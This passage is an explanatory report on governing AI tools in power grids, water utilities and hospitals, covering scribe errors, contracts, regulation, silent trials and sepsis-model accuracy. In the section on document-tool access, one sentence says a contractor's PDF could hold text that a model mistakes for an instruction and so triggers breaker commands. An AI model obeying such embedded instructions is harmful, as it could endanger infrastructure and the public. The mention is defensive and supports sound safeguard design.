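The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's transmission grid, has a better-documented project. Its engineers read outage requests, pick out keywords such as downed lines or transformers, and calculate how each item could affect the grid. Its pilot uses Genie, a generative AI product from the software company OATI, to do some of that reading. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, OATI built Genie from separate agents so that testers could validate each task by itself. They are testing the components this way now,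 and will test them in parallel before adding them step by step to the main outage application. CAISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* says that operators will keep making the final decisions and the AI will only advise them.

*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a later account by the vendor, OATI, describes Genie analysing more than 500 next-day outage requests and showing reviewers the evidence behind every recommendation. The number of requests shows how much the tool is used, but to judge whether it helps, an outsider would need to know how often it missed a conflict that an engineer would have caught.

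Water utilities may have to do more groundwork. At the Central Valley Water Reclamation Facility, a wastewater plant in Utah, early spending on advanced analytics software exposed gaps in data, system integration and hardware. According to Prasad and Mansell (2026), in *Building AI Readiness In Wastewater Utilities*, the plant now sends laboratory results and compliance figures through several reviewers to a final approver. Software flags outliers, and an audit trail records who changed a number and why. Both authors work at the plant and give no figures for errors or hours saved. Still, a utility that wants AI to draft its compliance reports needs this chain of review, because a mistyped laboratory result is worse in a fluent report than in a spreadsheet that looks unfinished.

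### How paperwork does harm

Tools are called "administrative" because of the documents they produce, but harm can follow in at least four ways once people use those documents. Researchers have measured errors in visit notes. Concerns about rankings, public notices and network access rest mostly on argument, so the examples of those below are invented.

**Errors in a clinical note can affect treatment.** In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, to check a sample of notes drafted by their AI scribe. Of 356 drafts, 18% left out something the physician would have included and 11.5% contained something the AI had made up. In 19 drafts (5.3%), the physician found an error that carried a serious or imminent risk if nobody corrected it. One draft added an unplanned instruction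 to start aspirin for ankle pain, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. The physicians made 7,545 notes with the scribe during the pilot, so at the same rate about 400 drafts would have contained an error that serious. The physicians were volunteers who rated notes from their own visits, and most checked fewer notes than the team had asked for, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

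An AI scribe's absurd mistakes are the least dangerous because any reader would notice them. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a cardiology clinic working in Dutch whose scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care. The clinic also caught a draft that a tired doctor could have signed, which advised continuing chemotherapy when the patient had only described a history of cancer.

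*AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes how errors in a signed note can carry forward. A wrong dose may reappear in the next medication list, and a later AI summary may repeat it. If the AI scribe leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may never learn that it was mentioned. Omissions are especially hard to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong.

The first control is a source check. The clinician should be able to click on a diagnosis, dose or instruction and see the words in the transcript that support it, and should compare any dose with the prescription record. This check catches invented details but few omissions, so the hospital also needs a sampling audit, in which a second person compares a random set of signed notes with the recordings. The Davis survey form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, though reading the note takes longer. Wisconsin's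 toolkit includes a language model that grades notes, which makes it practical to audit thousands of them. But the model may miss the same kinds of errors that the scribe makes, so people should still check some of the notes it grades.

The audit should include difficult visits. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* describes a test of 11 AI scribes on five standardised visits. Human notes scored higher on every visit, although two of the differences were not significant. In one visit, clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI averaged 20.3. When the patient and clinician wore masks, clinicians averaged 42.2 and the AI averaged 34.8.

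Aqrawi-Whitcomb (2026) argues in *Managing the AI Future* that a model ranking which roads to repair first can determine outcomes for thousands of people without making any final decision. The commentary is about public institutions under severe strain, such as those in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, and offers no documented case, but the effect doesn't depend on those conditions. Suppose a clinic has 40 free appointments and 200 referrals. A scheduling tool sorts the referrals, and a clerk books from the top. The clerk approves every booking, but the order of the list determines which 160 people wait. Similarly, a tool that orders repair jobs by the number of complaints would leave a neighbourhood where few people complain waiting longer.

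A written rule should therefore set the order, for example by clinical urgency and then waiting time, and the tool should only fill in the details. The office should log both the order the tool proposed and the order staff used. Every week, somebody should read a few cases from the bottom of the list. Aqrawi-Whitcomb also recommends a decision log, along with a protocol that names who can pause or reverse a decision.

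A public notice drafted by AI can be wrong. Suppose a water utility has told the north side of town to boil its water. A language model drafts an update and reuses a sentence from an old notice, so the draft says the whole town's water is safe. The communications officer has no laboratory result to check the draft against, corrects only the punctuation, and publishes it.

Communications offices are a natural place to use AI writing tools, so it is easy to overlook that safety notices need a separate procedure. CDE Lightband gives its communications and marketing teams full access to AI so that they can be "a little bit creative", which is sensible for a newsletter. In a safety notice, each street, time and instruction should come directly from the outage system or the laboratory result, and staff should agree the wording in advance. An operator or chemist should confirm the facts, and the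 tool's account should have no permission to publish.

Chatbots need a stricter version of the same control, because no one reads their answers before customers do. The American Public Power Association reports that one utility's chatbot gave customers the information they needed for 78% of questions. That may be good service for billing, but during a boil-water notice the chatbot should show the approved text and a telephone number.

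**A document tool's access can reach operational networks.** A tool that handles paperwork for planned outages needs data on which breakers are open. The quickest way to provide it is to reuse an existing control-system account, which can also send commands. An intruder who takes over the tool can then open a breaker. A contractor's PDF could conceivably cause the same thing if it contains text that the model mistakes for an instruction.

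Secure hosting solves only part of this problem, because it keeps outsiders away from the servers but does not limit what the tool's own login can do in each connected system. Kurrant's *California ISO Tests Energy-Focused AI Tool from OATI* reports that OATI runs Genie in private data centres that meet the grid's cybersecurity standards, and that the platform can integrate with several other OATI systems. The tool should have its own account with narrow permissions, which can read a copy of the operational data that the plant exports but cannot write to operational systems. An engineer should test this by trying to send a harmless command through the account and confirming that it fails.

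### From drafting to deciding

These controls are designed for the tool's original job, but people tend to ask a useful tool to do a little more.

Genie began by reading outage paperwork, but the ambitions for it go much further. OATI told Latitude Media that there would "eventually" be hundreds of agents on the platform. Energy Central's *California is set to become the first US state to manage power*, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, adds that a successful tool could eventually trigger real-time decisions to reroute power. CAISO rightly promises that suggestions will stay advisory, and it says any new capability will go through testing, review and executive approval. But mistakes in rerouting power would have far more serious consequences than mistakes in picking out keywords.

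On a ward, an administrative tool may begin to influence clinical decisions without any new software. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, participants valued a scribe's prompts about assessments they had missed, such as a risk assessment, but worried that its summaries could influence their reasoning. A reminder might prevent a suicide, but a tool that suggests what to ask already influences what the doctor finds out, so both reactions are reasonable. Medical Economics (2026) describes doctors becoming editors of their notes rather than authors, and mentions anecdotal reports of clinicians who don't recognise their own notes.

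The easiest sign to measure is how much staff change the drafts. At Davis, the median draft had 9% of its words changed, and 14.9% of the 960 notes with data were left unchanged. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking both heavily edited and unedited notes to detect changes in how carefully physicians review them. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, so comparing each physician with their own past makes more sense than comparing them with a hospital-wide target.

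The edit rate can fall because the tool has improved or because doctors are reading its drafts less carefully, and only the sampling audit can distinguish the two. In a hypothetical example, doctors change 9% of the words in January, and an auditor finds serious errors in 5 of every 100 drafts. By June, doctors change only 3%. If the auditor now finds serious errors in 1 of every 100 drafts, the tool has improved, but if the figure is still 5, doctors are reading less carefully. The auditor needs the drafts as well as the signed notes to make this comparison, so the hospital has to keep both.

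The software may also have changed, since the vendor controls an ambient scribe and, as Afshar and Baumann point out, may update it without notice. Their team tracks daily measures of use and documentation over rolling two-week periods and tests for significant shifts. When the team finds one, it looks for the cause with the operations staff.

Other signs don't show up in edit rates:

- Staff approve drafts faster than anyone could read them.
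- Another department starts using the output for something new, such as billing from the notes.
- The tool gains a score, a ranking or a recommended next step that wasn't in the original plan.
- Somebody widens its account "temporarily" to get round a fault.
- Nobody on the current shift has done the job without it.

The list of things the AI will not do is the best reference for judging whether an administrative tool has taken on other work. Every few months, someone outside the project should compare the list with the tool's actual permissions and uses. If a scheduling tool has started choosing which patients are seen first, the hospital should either stop it from ranking patients or treat it as a new tool and start again with an offline test.

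## Legal duties and contract terms to settle before connection

A written list of what a tool will not do guides the operator's staff, but it binds the vendor only if it is in the contract. Some tools are also subject to laws that no contract can waive. Contract terms and legal duties are best settled before the tool receives any operational data, because the operator has less bargaining power once the vendor has the data. The operator has to determine whether the law regulates the tool, who is accountable for it, what the vendor must promise and who can switch it off.

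### Is the tool regulated in the EU?

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses that can qualify, including AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's recitals, which help to interpret the articles but create no duties, describe a safety component as something that directly protects the infrastructure or people's health and safety, but that the system could run without. One of their examples is monitoring water pressure.

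If the invented town were in Europe, a model that watches for dangerous pressure in the mains would probably be high-risk, and the crew-scheduling tool would not. The chlorine tool is harder to classify because it does routine treatment work, but a bad dose endangers people. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system in critical infrastructure is high-risk, so a utility should get the vendor's classification in writing, with reasons.

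The recitals also exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity, so a program that only monitors the network for intruders falls outside this entry. If the same product also monitors pump readings to warn of a burst main, the exclusion probably no longer applies.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, is now 2 August 2028. A hospital may have to plan for both dates, since Annex III includes emergency patient triage, while AI built into a scanner would normally follow the later date. The amendments also clarify scope, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, so the operator's lawyers should work from the amended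 text.

Contracts should cover the subject despite the delay, because a five-year contract signed in late 2026 runs until late 2031, well past both dates. By then, the user of a high-risk tool will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. The user can't keep logs if the vendor doesn't supply usable ones.

Two changes after purchase can also alter the legal position. A utility that gives a tool a new, high-risk purpose can take on the provider's much heavier duties, for example by using a maintenance tool to guard against bursts. And tools already on the market before the deadline are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the cut-off for existing systems has moved with the new deadlines. A large model update could therefore bring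 an old tool under the law. (Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline, so a municipal utility should ask whether that applies to it.)

### Is it regulated in the United States?

The US has no equivalent general law for organisations that use AI, so the answer comes from the rules of each industry.

Of the three sectors, power utilities have the strictest legal duties. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards, and once federal regulators approve them, they bind the owners and operators of the high-voltage grid, including city-owned utilities. The cybersecurity standards cover computers whose failure or misuse could affect that grid within 15 minutes. An AI tool on such a computer is subject to the same rules on access and testing changes as any other software. The standards also restrict who may see sensitive information about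 these systems, so a utility can violate them before it starts using a tool by sending the vendor a network diagram the vendor isn't allowed to see.

For the more important systems, utilities also need a plan for managing supplier risks, including how suppliers will report incidents and known vulnerabilities. But the standard doesn't set the final contract terms, so a utility can comply and still end up with weak ones. The standards generally leave out local distribution lines. A small town's utility that only distributes power may therefore have few duties under them, but it should check its NERC registration to confirm.

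Water utilities have no comparable set of mandatory cybersecurity standards. But federal law requires community water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to electronic and automated systems, and to keep an emergency response plan. A new AI tool belongs in that assessment. State treatment rules also apply whatever software a plant uses. For instance, where Illinois requires a person to restart a treatment process, an AI tool can't do it.

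For hospitals, the main question is whether the tool is a medical device. Congress excluded some decision software from that category in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The software has to meet all four of these criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart monitor's waveform.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
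- It supports a health professional's decision. Software for patients and caregivers is generally a device, as the CITI Program, a training provider, notes in its outline of the criteria.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't primarily rely on the software.

A tool that warns of deteriorating patients by analysing the heart monitor's waveform fails the first criterion. One that uses the readings nurses enter in the chart might qualify, but only if the nurse can see which readings led to the warning. A score of "87% risk" with no explanation would be hard to defend, and even a full explanation is of little use if the nurse has no time to read it. The hospital should ask the vendor for either proof of FDA authorisation or a written argument on each criterion. A hospital that builds its own tool should ask itself the same questions.

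FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026. Critics had complained that the 2022 version added conditions with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* describes the new version as non-binding and says it includes enforcement discretion, which means FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules against some products. The statute is still binding. A hospital can't count on FDA having reviewed a tool that falls outside the device definition, so the hospital's own testing matters more.

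The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies whether or not the tool is a medical device. A vendor must sign a business associate agreement before it handles identifiable patient data for the hospital.

### State laws and the 2026 executive order

Montana has a binding but limited law on AI that controls infrastructure. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires anyone who uses such a system at a critical facility to write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts. The policy is due "after deploying the system", but operators should write it before connection so that they can identify unacceptable risks before the system is in use.

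The law covers only systems that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in one. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) doesn't define that phrase, but it exempts cybersecurity tools, narrow procedural tasks and many chatbots. Most of the administrative tools in the previous section would probably be exempt. Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* and Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1521* (2026) would impose similar duties, so operators in those states should check the bills' status.

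California considered a much stricter rule. CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) tracks a bill that would have required state agencies to monitor AI at critical infrastructure in real time and have a person approve each action beforehand. If prior approval was too disruptive, the agency could have reviewed the actions periodically instead. A committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, so it is not law, and it would not have covered city-owned utilities.

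The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives instructions to federal agencies and places no new duty on operators. Among other things, it tells agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which operators may join voluntarily, and to help rural hospitals and local utilities get cybersecurity tools. The "Binding Operational Directives" it mentions are for federal civilian systems. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* also finds no new regulatory obligations for higher education, which is relevant to university hospitals.

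The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners and NIST's risk framework are both voluntary. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on responsible use of AI in September 2025 that is also voluntary. It covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, bias, staff training and confidential reporting of safety events. A hospital doesn't lose its accreditation for ignoring this guidance, but after an accident it may struggle to explain why it did. Voluntary guidance can also acquire legal force, as NIST's framework partly has in Montana, and any operator can make a recommendation binding on a vendor by writing it into the contract.

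### Who is accountable?

An AI tool at a water plant may involve four companies: the one that made the model, the supplier of the control equipment, the integrator that connected them and a contractor that maintains the network. CISA and its partners want the operator to define each company's responsibilities, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an accident.

The contracts should say who checks the data after a sensor change, who must keep records and who leads the investigation after a failure. Suppose the integrator replaces a vibration sensor and the new one reports in different units. The pump-monitoring tool misses a failing bearing and the pump breaks. The model's maker blames the data, the integrator says nobody mentioned units, and the utility pays for the pump.

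Inside the organisation, one named person should own each tool. It should usually be someone who runs the affected work, such as the head of water operations or a senior nurse, because the IT department can't judge whether a recommended dose makes sense. A one-page record is enough for a small operator. It should name:

- the owner, and a deputy for nights and holidays
- the person who can approve new data, permissions or uses
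- the person who reviews the tool's output and errors
- the person who contacts the vendor and any regulator after an incident

Senior managers have to approve this record because the owner needs time and authority to do the job. A useful idea in California's bill was to designate at least one employee for oversight and train them every year.

A contract can't transfer all accountability. The water utility still has to deliver safe water, and the clinician still has to justify the treatment. Software vendors also commonly cap their liability. In a hypothetical case, a tool that costs $20,000 a year might contribute to a pipe burst that costs $400,000, but a cap of one year's fees would limit the vendor's payment to $20,000. The utility should ask for a higher cap and ask its insurer what the policy covers, but it shouldn't treat another party's promise to pay as a reason to give a tool more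 authority.

### What must the vendor promise?

CISA and its partners list what to demand from suppliers of industrial equipment. The first six rows of the table are that list rewritten as contract terms. The last row is an addition, and the deadlines are examples.

| Subject | What the contract should say | How the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded AI | The vendor lists every AI feature, what data it reads and what it can change, and updates the list before adding a feature | Compare the list with the product's menus and settings |
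| Components | The vendor supplies a software bill of materials (a list of the software inside the product), names the supplier of each model and says where it runs | Ask for the list before signing, and again after each major update |
| Data | The vendor uses the data only to provide this service, trains no models on it without written consent, keeps it encrypted in agreed locations and deletes it when the contract ends | Ask for a diagram of where the data goes, and look for unexpected outgoing connections |
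| Internet link | The equipment keeps doing its basic job without a connection, and the vendor lists any features that stop | Disconnect it during the acceptance test |
| Known faults | The vendor gives notice within 24 hours of finding signs that the AI can give improper advice or take a wrong action, including at another customer's site | Ask for past notices and a named contact |
| Disabling AI | The operator can turn off each AI feature without the vendor's help, an extra fee or loss of warranty | Turn each one off before final payment |
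| Model changes | The vendor gives 30 days' notice, describes the change and lets the operator delay it or return to the old version | Record the version number in the tool's log |

The data clause has to be in force before the first transfer, because a vendor that has trained a model on the data may be unable to remove what the model learned, even after deleting the files. The agencies warn that even short-lived readings such as pressure and voltage can persist in a model this way. They also advise operators to find out whether a foreign government could compel the vendor to act against their interests.

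Contracts need to require vendors to report faults as well as security breaches. A sepsis model may miss cases in patients on a particular drug without having a security flaw, so a standard clause on vulnerabilities wouldn't oblige the vendor to report the problem. Vendors will worry about having to report every odd answer, so a reasonable compromise is to require notice when an error could affect safety or service, or when it keeps recurring.

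Model changes need their own clause because an update can alter a tool's behaviour without changing its interface. Notice gives the operator time to retest the tool before relying on it again. Thirty days' notice is too long for an urgent security patch, so the contract should let the vendor install those quickly, provided that they don't include a new model. Some cloud vendors run one version for all customers and can't restore the old one, so the operator needs to be able to turn the feature off until it has finished testing.

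If the tool runs in the cloud, the contract should also specify who handles security, who responds to an incident and what records the operator may audit. Before buying a separate AI product for existing equipment, the operator should get the equipment supplier's agreement. Otherwise, the supplier may refuse to support the equipment, such as a pump controller, once an unapproved tool is connected to it.

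### Who can switch it off?

According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, a Montana bill originally required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. An amendment removed that requirement before the bill passed. The EU's rules will require high-risk AI systems to have a way for a person to stop them, but most US operators have to get this ability through the contract.

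Whoever is on shift should have the authority to turn the tool off. An operator who sees it making strange changes at 3 a.m. shouldn't have to find a manager, open a support ticket or prove that the tool is wrong. Turning it back on can be left to the tool's owner, since a needless stop only makes the plant slightly less efficient until morning.

The vendor may also be able to switch the system off. It could suspend an account over a disputed invoice, retire the product or go bankrupt. The contract should therefore require notice before any suspension and keep basic controls out of the subscription, so that a late payment can't stop a town's water pump.

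### When the operator is too small to negotiate

A large hospital group can ask for extensive changes to a vendor's contract, but a town with two water operators and a part-time lawyer will probably get the standard terms and may have nobody who can read a software bill of materials.

Joint purchasing is the most promising remedy. Public power utilities already buy electricity through joint agencies, and hospitals buy supplies through purchasing groups, so some of the necessary organizations exist. Suppose, with invented figures, that 12 towns each want a $15,000 pump tool. Together they offer the vendor a $180,000 sale, and for another $10,000 each they can hire a $120,000 specialist to check the terms, test updates and answer questions. The towns should install updates a few at a time, because a bad version could otherwise reach all 12 on the same day.

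A small operator can also borrow expertise from a larger neighbour, a trade association or a state agency. Federal help is less certain. The June order told CISA to make cybersecurity tools more accessible to rural hospitals and local utilities, and the White House says that Gold Eagle, a programme it launched in July, is expanding private-sector access to advanced models, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. These measures may help a town find weaknesses in its network, but the town would still need someone to fix them, and neither measure provides legal advice.

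An operator that can negotiate only a few changes to the contract should prioritize limits on data use, the right to disable AI features, and notice of faults and model changes. If the vendor refuses these, the operator can give the tool exported data with the sensitive parts removed, or decline the feature.

Declining AI automation is often a good decision. A town whose pumps rarely fail may do well enough with a mechanic and a vibration meter. But the refusal has to be explicit, because ordinary equipment increasingly comes with AI built in. The purchase order for a new pump controller should say that the vendor will deliver it with all AI features off and that no update will turn them on. Someone should check the settings when the controller arrives and after every update.

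## Silent trials and the evidence needed to move on

A contract can require a vendor to report faults and model changes, but the operator still has to find out whether the tool works on its own equipment or patients. The quickest tests should come first, since an afternoon with old records could rule out a tool before the operator watches it on live data for a year.

### From old records to live data

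Hospital researchers usually begin with recorded data, a step before the simulations and hardware tests that CISA and its partners recommend for industrial equipment, and they have written more about the silent trial at the end. For the invented town's pump tool, the combined sequence would have four steps:

1. Run the tool on old vibration readings. The team picks years that the vendor didn't use for training, withholds the repair records, and then compares the tool's warnings with the bearings that failed.
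2. Run it in a simulator. A software model of the pump is crude, but the team can try dozens of situations in a day. Software copies of the plant's controllers speed this up when the physical effects don't matter.
3. Run it on real equipment that supplies nobody. A spare pump on a test bench, with the same sensor and controller as the working pumps, can reveal a loose sensor mount or readings that arrive too late to be useful.
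4. Run it silently on live data from the working pumps.

A small utility may not have a test bench. The agencies suggest asking the vendor how it tested the product and what the tests depended on, such as a particular operating system or communication protocol. If the vendor tested with a newer controller than the utility owns, the utility still has to do the third step, perhaps at a larger neighbour's plant. The agencies also warn against exposing production data in test systems, so the team should first remove anything sensitive from the old readings.

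A hospital can follow the same order with a test copy of its record system and fictitious patients. For AI that reads scans, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for stress tests on difficult inputs, such as images badly distorted by metal, before the tool leaves the silent stage.

### What a silent trial can find

*The silent trial* describes a model for predicting which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. Its accuracy was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial.

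The researchers found that the infants' ages and the mix of left and right kidneys differed from those in the earlier data, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these problems, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. The useless predictions couldn't have affected anyone's treatment because no clinician had seen them.

Silent trials also find practical problems that don't show up in old records. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists inputs that fail to arrive, gaps in the data, delays, and more alerts than staff could handle. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* adds how often the model is used on patients it wasn't designed for. The same paper recommends locking the model before the trial, because if the model keeps changing, the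 hospital learns little about the version it will eventually use.

While the tool runs in the background, the team also needs to keep a separate record of what happened, since reviewing only the tool's alarms would never reveal a failure it missed. For the pumps, the team should log every failed bearing, including those the tool did not flag. Whoever judges whether a bearing was failing shouldn't know what the tool predicted.

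The results can also shape how an organisation sets up the tool. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial in England's National Health Service whose findings the team used to choose the tool's settings and prepare its formal safety case.

Silent trials have no standard method or name. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) notes that they are also called silent evaluations, shadow trials and shadow evaluations, and describes local evidence of performance, equity and safety as a major gap. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of clinical AI after development and found only 18 that met its criteria, including silent trials and studies of tools in use. It describes the evidence from silent trials as conceptually unsettled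 and the evidence from live use as limited, mostly from wealthy countries and weighted towards radiology. The search covered only peer-reviewed work in English, so it would have missed trials that hospitals did not publish.

The main limitation of a silent trial is that it can't show whether the tool helps. Nobody sees the output or acts on it, so the team doesn't learn whether staff would ignore warnings or start treatment sooner. A hospital can't assume the manufacturer has already collected this evidence. *Transforming sepsis management* reports that prospective clinical trials support fewer than 10% of the AI medical devices the FDA has approved.

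The same paper raises the ethical problem that a silent tool may correctly predict a patient's sepsis while the staff know nothing about it. This is easier to defend early in a trial, because nobody yet knows whether the warnings are accurate, and acting on wrong ones could also hurt people. But the trial plan should specify what happens if a team member notices an emergency in the output. The reasonable response is to tell the ward or control room at once and mark that case in the results as no longer silent.

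### Two sepsis models

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using a sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019. Its AUC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) and raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations, so only about 12% of the alerts were right. It caught just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

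Part of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also have missed even more patients. A hospital can avoid both arguments by writing down its definition of sepsis and its alert threshold before its own trial begins.

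Epic has since replaced the model. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, version 2 came out in November 2022 and trains on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat version 1 on every measure at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1.

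Version 2 is an improvement, but its results varied a lot between sites. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. The model also can't make reliable predictions in the first hour unless a blood count is available. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis before then, who made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. A hospital with a slow laboratory should expect worse results than the published ones.

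According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 as of August 2025. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that the accuracy of several Epic models was lower and more variable in outside studies than Epic had reported, so the problem isn't limited to sepsis.

The University of California San Diego's COMPOSER is the more encouraging case, because its researchers measured deaths as well as accuracy. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared outcomes before and after two emergency departments began sending COMPOSER's alerts to nurses. The study covered 6,217 adults with sepsis from January 2021 to April 2023. HealthDay (2024) gives the result as a drop in mortality of 1.9 percentage points, or 17% in relative terms, which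 implies a fall from roughly 11 deaths per 100 patients to 9. (UC San Diego Health (2024) quotes a researcher who says COMPOSER works "silently", but nurses saw its alerts, so this was not a silent trial.)

A fall of that size would be valuable, but the hospital didn't randomise patients, the developers evaluated their own tool, and the study began during the pandemic, when both patients and care were changing. A later study, *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, used COMPOSER to sort patients by risk, but it cites the original study's 17% figure rather than measuring the benefit again. Wong and colleagues didn't design their 2026 study of Epic's version 2 to measure deaths, so it has no equivalent figure. A hospital buying either tool should run its own silent trial, then track outcomes once staff can see the alerts.

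### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a tool has handled *n* independent cases without a serious error. If its true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper bound on the error rate.

If the tool handles 300 cases without a serious error, the 95% upper bound on its serious error rate is about 3/300, or 1%. A tool that makes a serious error in 1% of cases would still get through 300 cases without one about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The team can therefore claim a rate below 1%, but no lower. At 50,000 cases a year, a rate just under 1% could mean almost 500 serious errors. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the team would need 3,000 cases without a serious error. A single serious error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

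The cases have to be independent. Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the median patient at Michigan had 93 scores, so 300 correct scores could come from three or four patients. Similarly, 300 readings from one healthy pump on one afternoon are closer to one case than to 300.

Equipment failures can be too rare for a short trial to prove much. If six bearings fail during the town's silent trial and the tool catches all six, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39%. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 50% because it is accurate only for larger values of *n*.) To get a better estimate, the town needs records of failures from earlier years or from other towns with similar pumps.

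### Why most alarms can be false

A tool can have good accuracy figures and still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose 2% of patients have a condition, and a tool has 80% sensitivity, meaning it flags 80% of those who have it. It also has 90% specificity, meaning it correctly stays quiet for 90% of those who don't. Among 1,000 patients, the results would look like this:

| | Has the condition | Doesn't have it | Total |
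|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms (14%) are correct. The tool wrongly flags only a small share of healthy patients, but there are so many healthy patients that most of the alarms are false.

A vendor can make the same tool look much better by testing it on a file in which half the patients are ill. With 500 ill and 500 healthy patients, and the same sensitivity and specificity, it would raise 400 true alarms and 50 false ones, so 89% of its alarms would be right. This is why CISA and its partners want operators to compare the number of false alarms with how often the real event occurs. It is also a good reason to test on live data, where the event happens at its normal rate.

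The calculation matches real results quite well. In the 2026 study, 4.1% of the Michigan patients analyzed developed sepsis, and the model had 60% sensitivity and 83% specificity. For 1,000 patients, that gives about 25 true alarms and 163 false ones, so 13% of the alarms are correct, the figure Wong and colleagues report.

Even that figure counts each patient once. Of all the individual high scores, only 2% to 4% were followed by sepsis within four hours. A hospital should ask a vendor which number it is quoting, since nurses receive the alerts one at a time.

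Whether 14% is good enough depends on the consequences of each false alarm. Checking seven patients to find one with sepsis may be worthwhile if each check takes a nurse two minutes and nurses keep responding to the alarms. The same accuracy would be unacceptable if each alarm shut down a pump.

### Rare emergencies

Months of normal operation provide very little evidence about how a tool will behave in an emergency. Suppose a flood cuts power to the town's water plant about once every ten years. A 12-month silent trial has roughly a one in ten chance of including one. If it doesn't, there are zero flood cases, and the 3/*n* rule gives no bound for floods, no matter how many normal days the tool has handled.

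Emergencies also change many things at once. During the flood, the plant runs on a generator, half the pumps are off, some sensors are under water and operators are overriding the controllers. The tool may have handled each of these conditions separately but never all together.

Simulation helps because the team can create a flood whenever it wants. It can also use fault injection, which means causing faults deliberately to see what the tool does. On the test bench, the team could:

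- freeze a sensor at its last reading
- cut off the data for ten minutes, then send it all at once
- switch a reading from one unit to another
- stop two pumps together while a third is already out for repair

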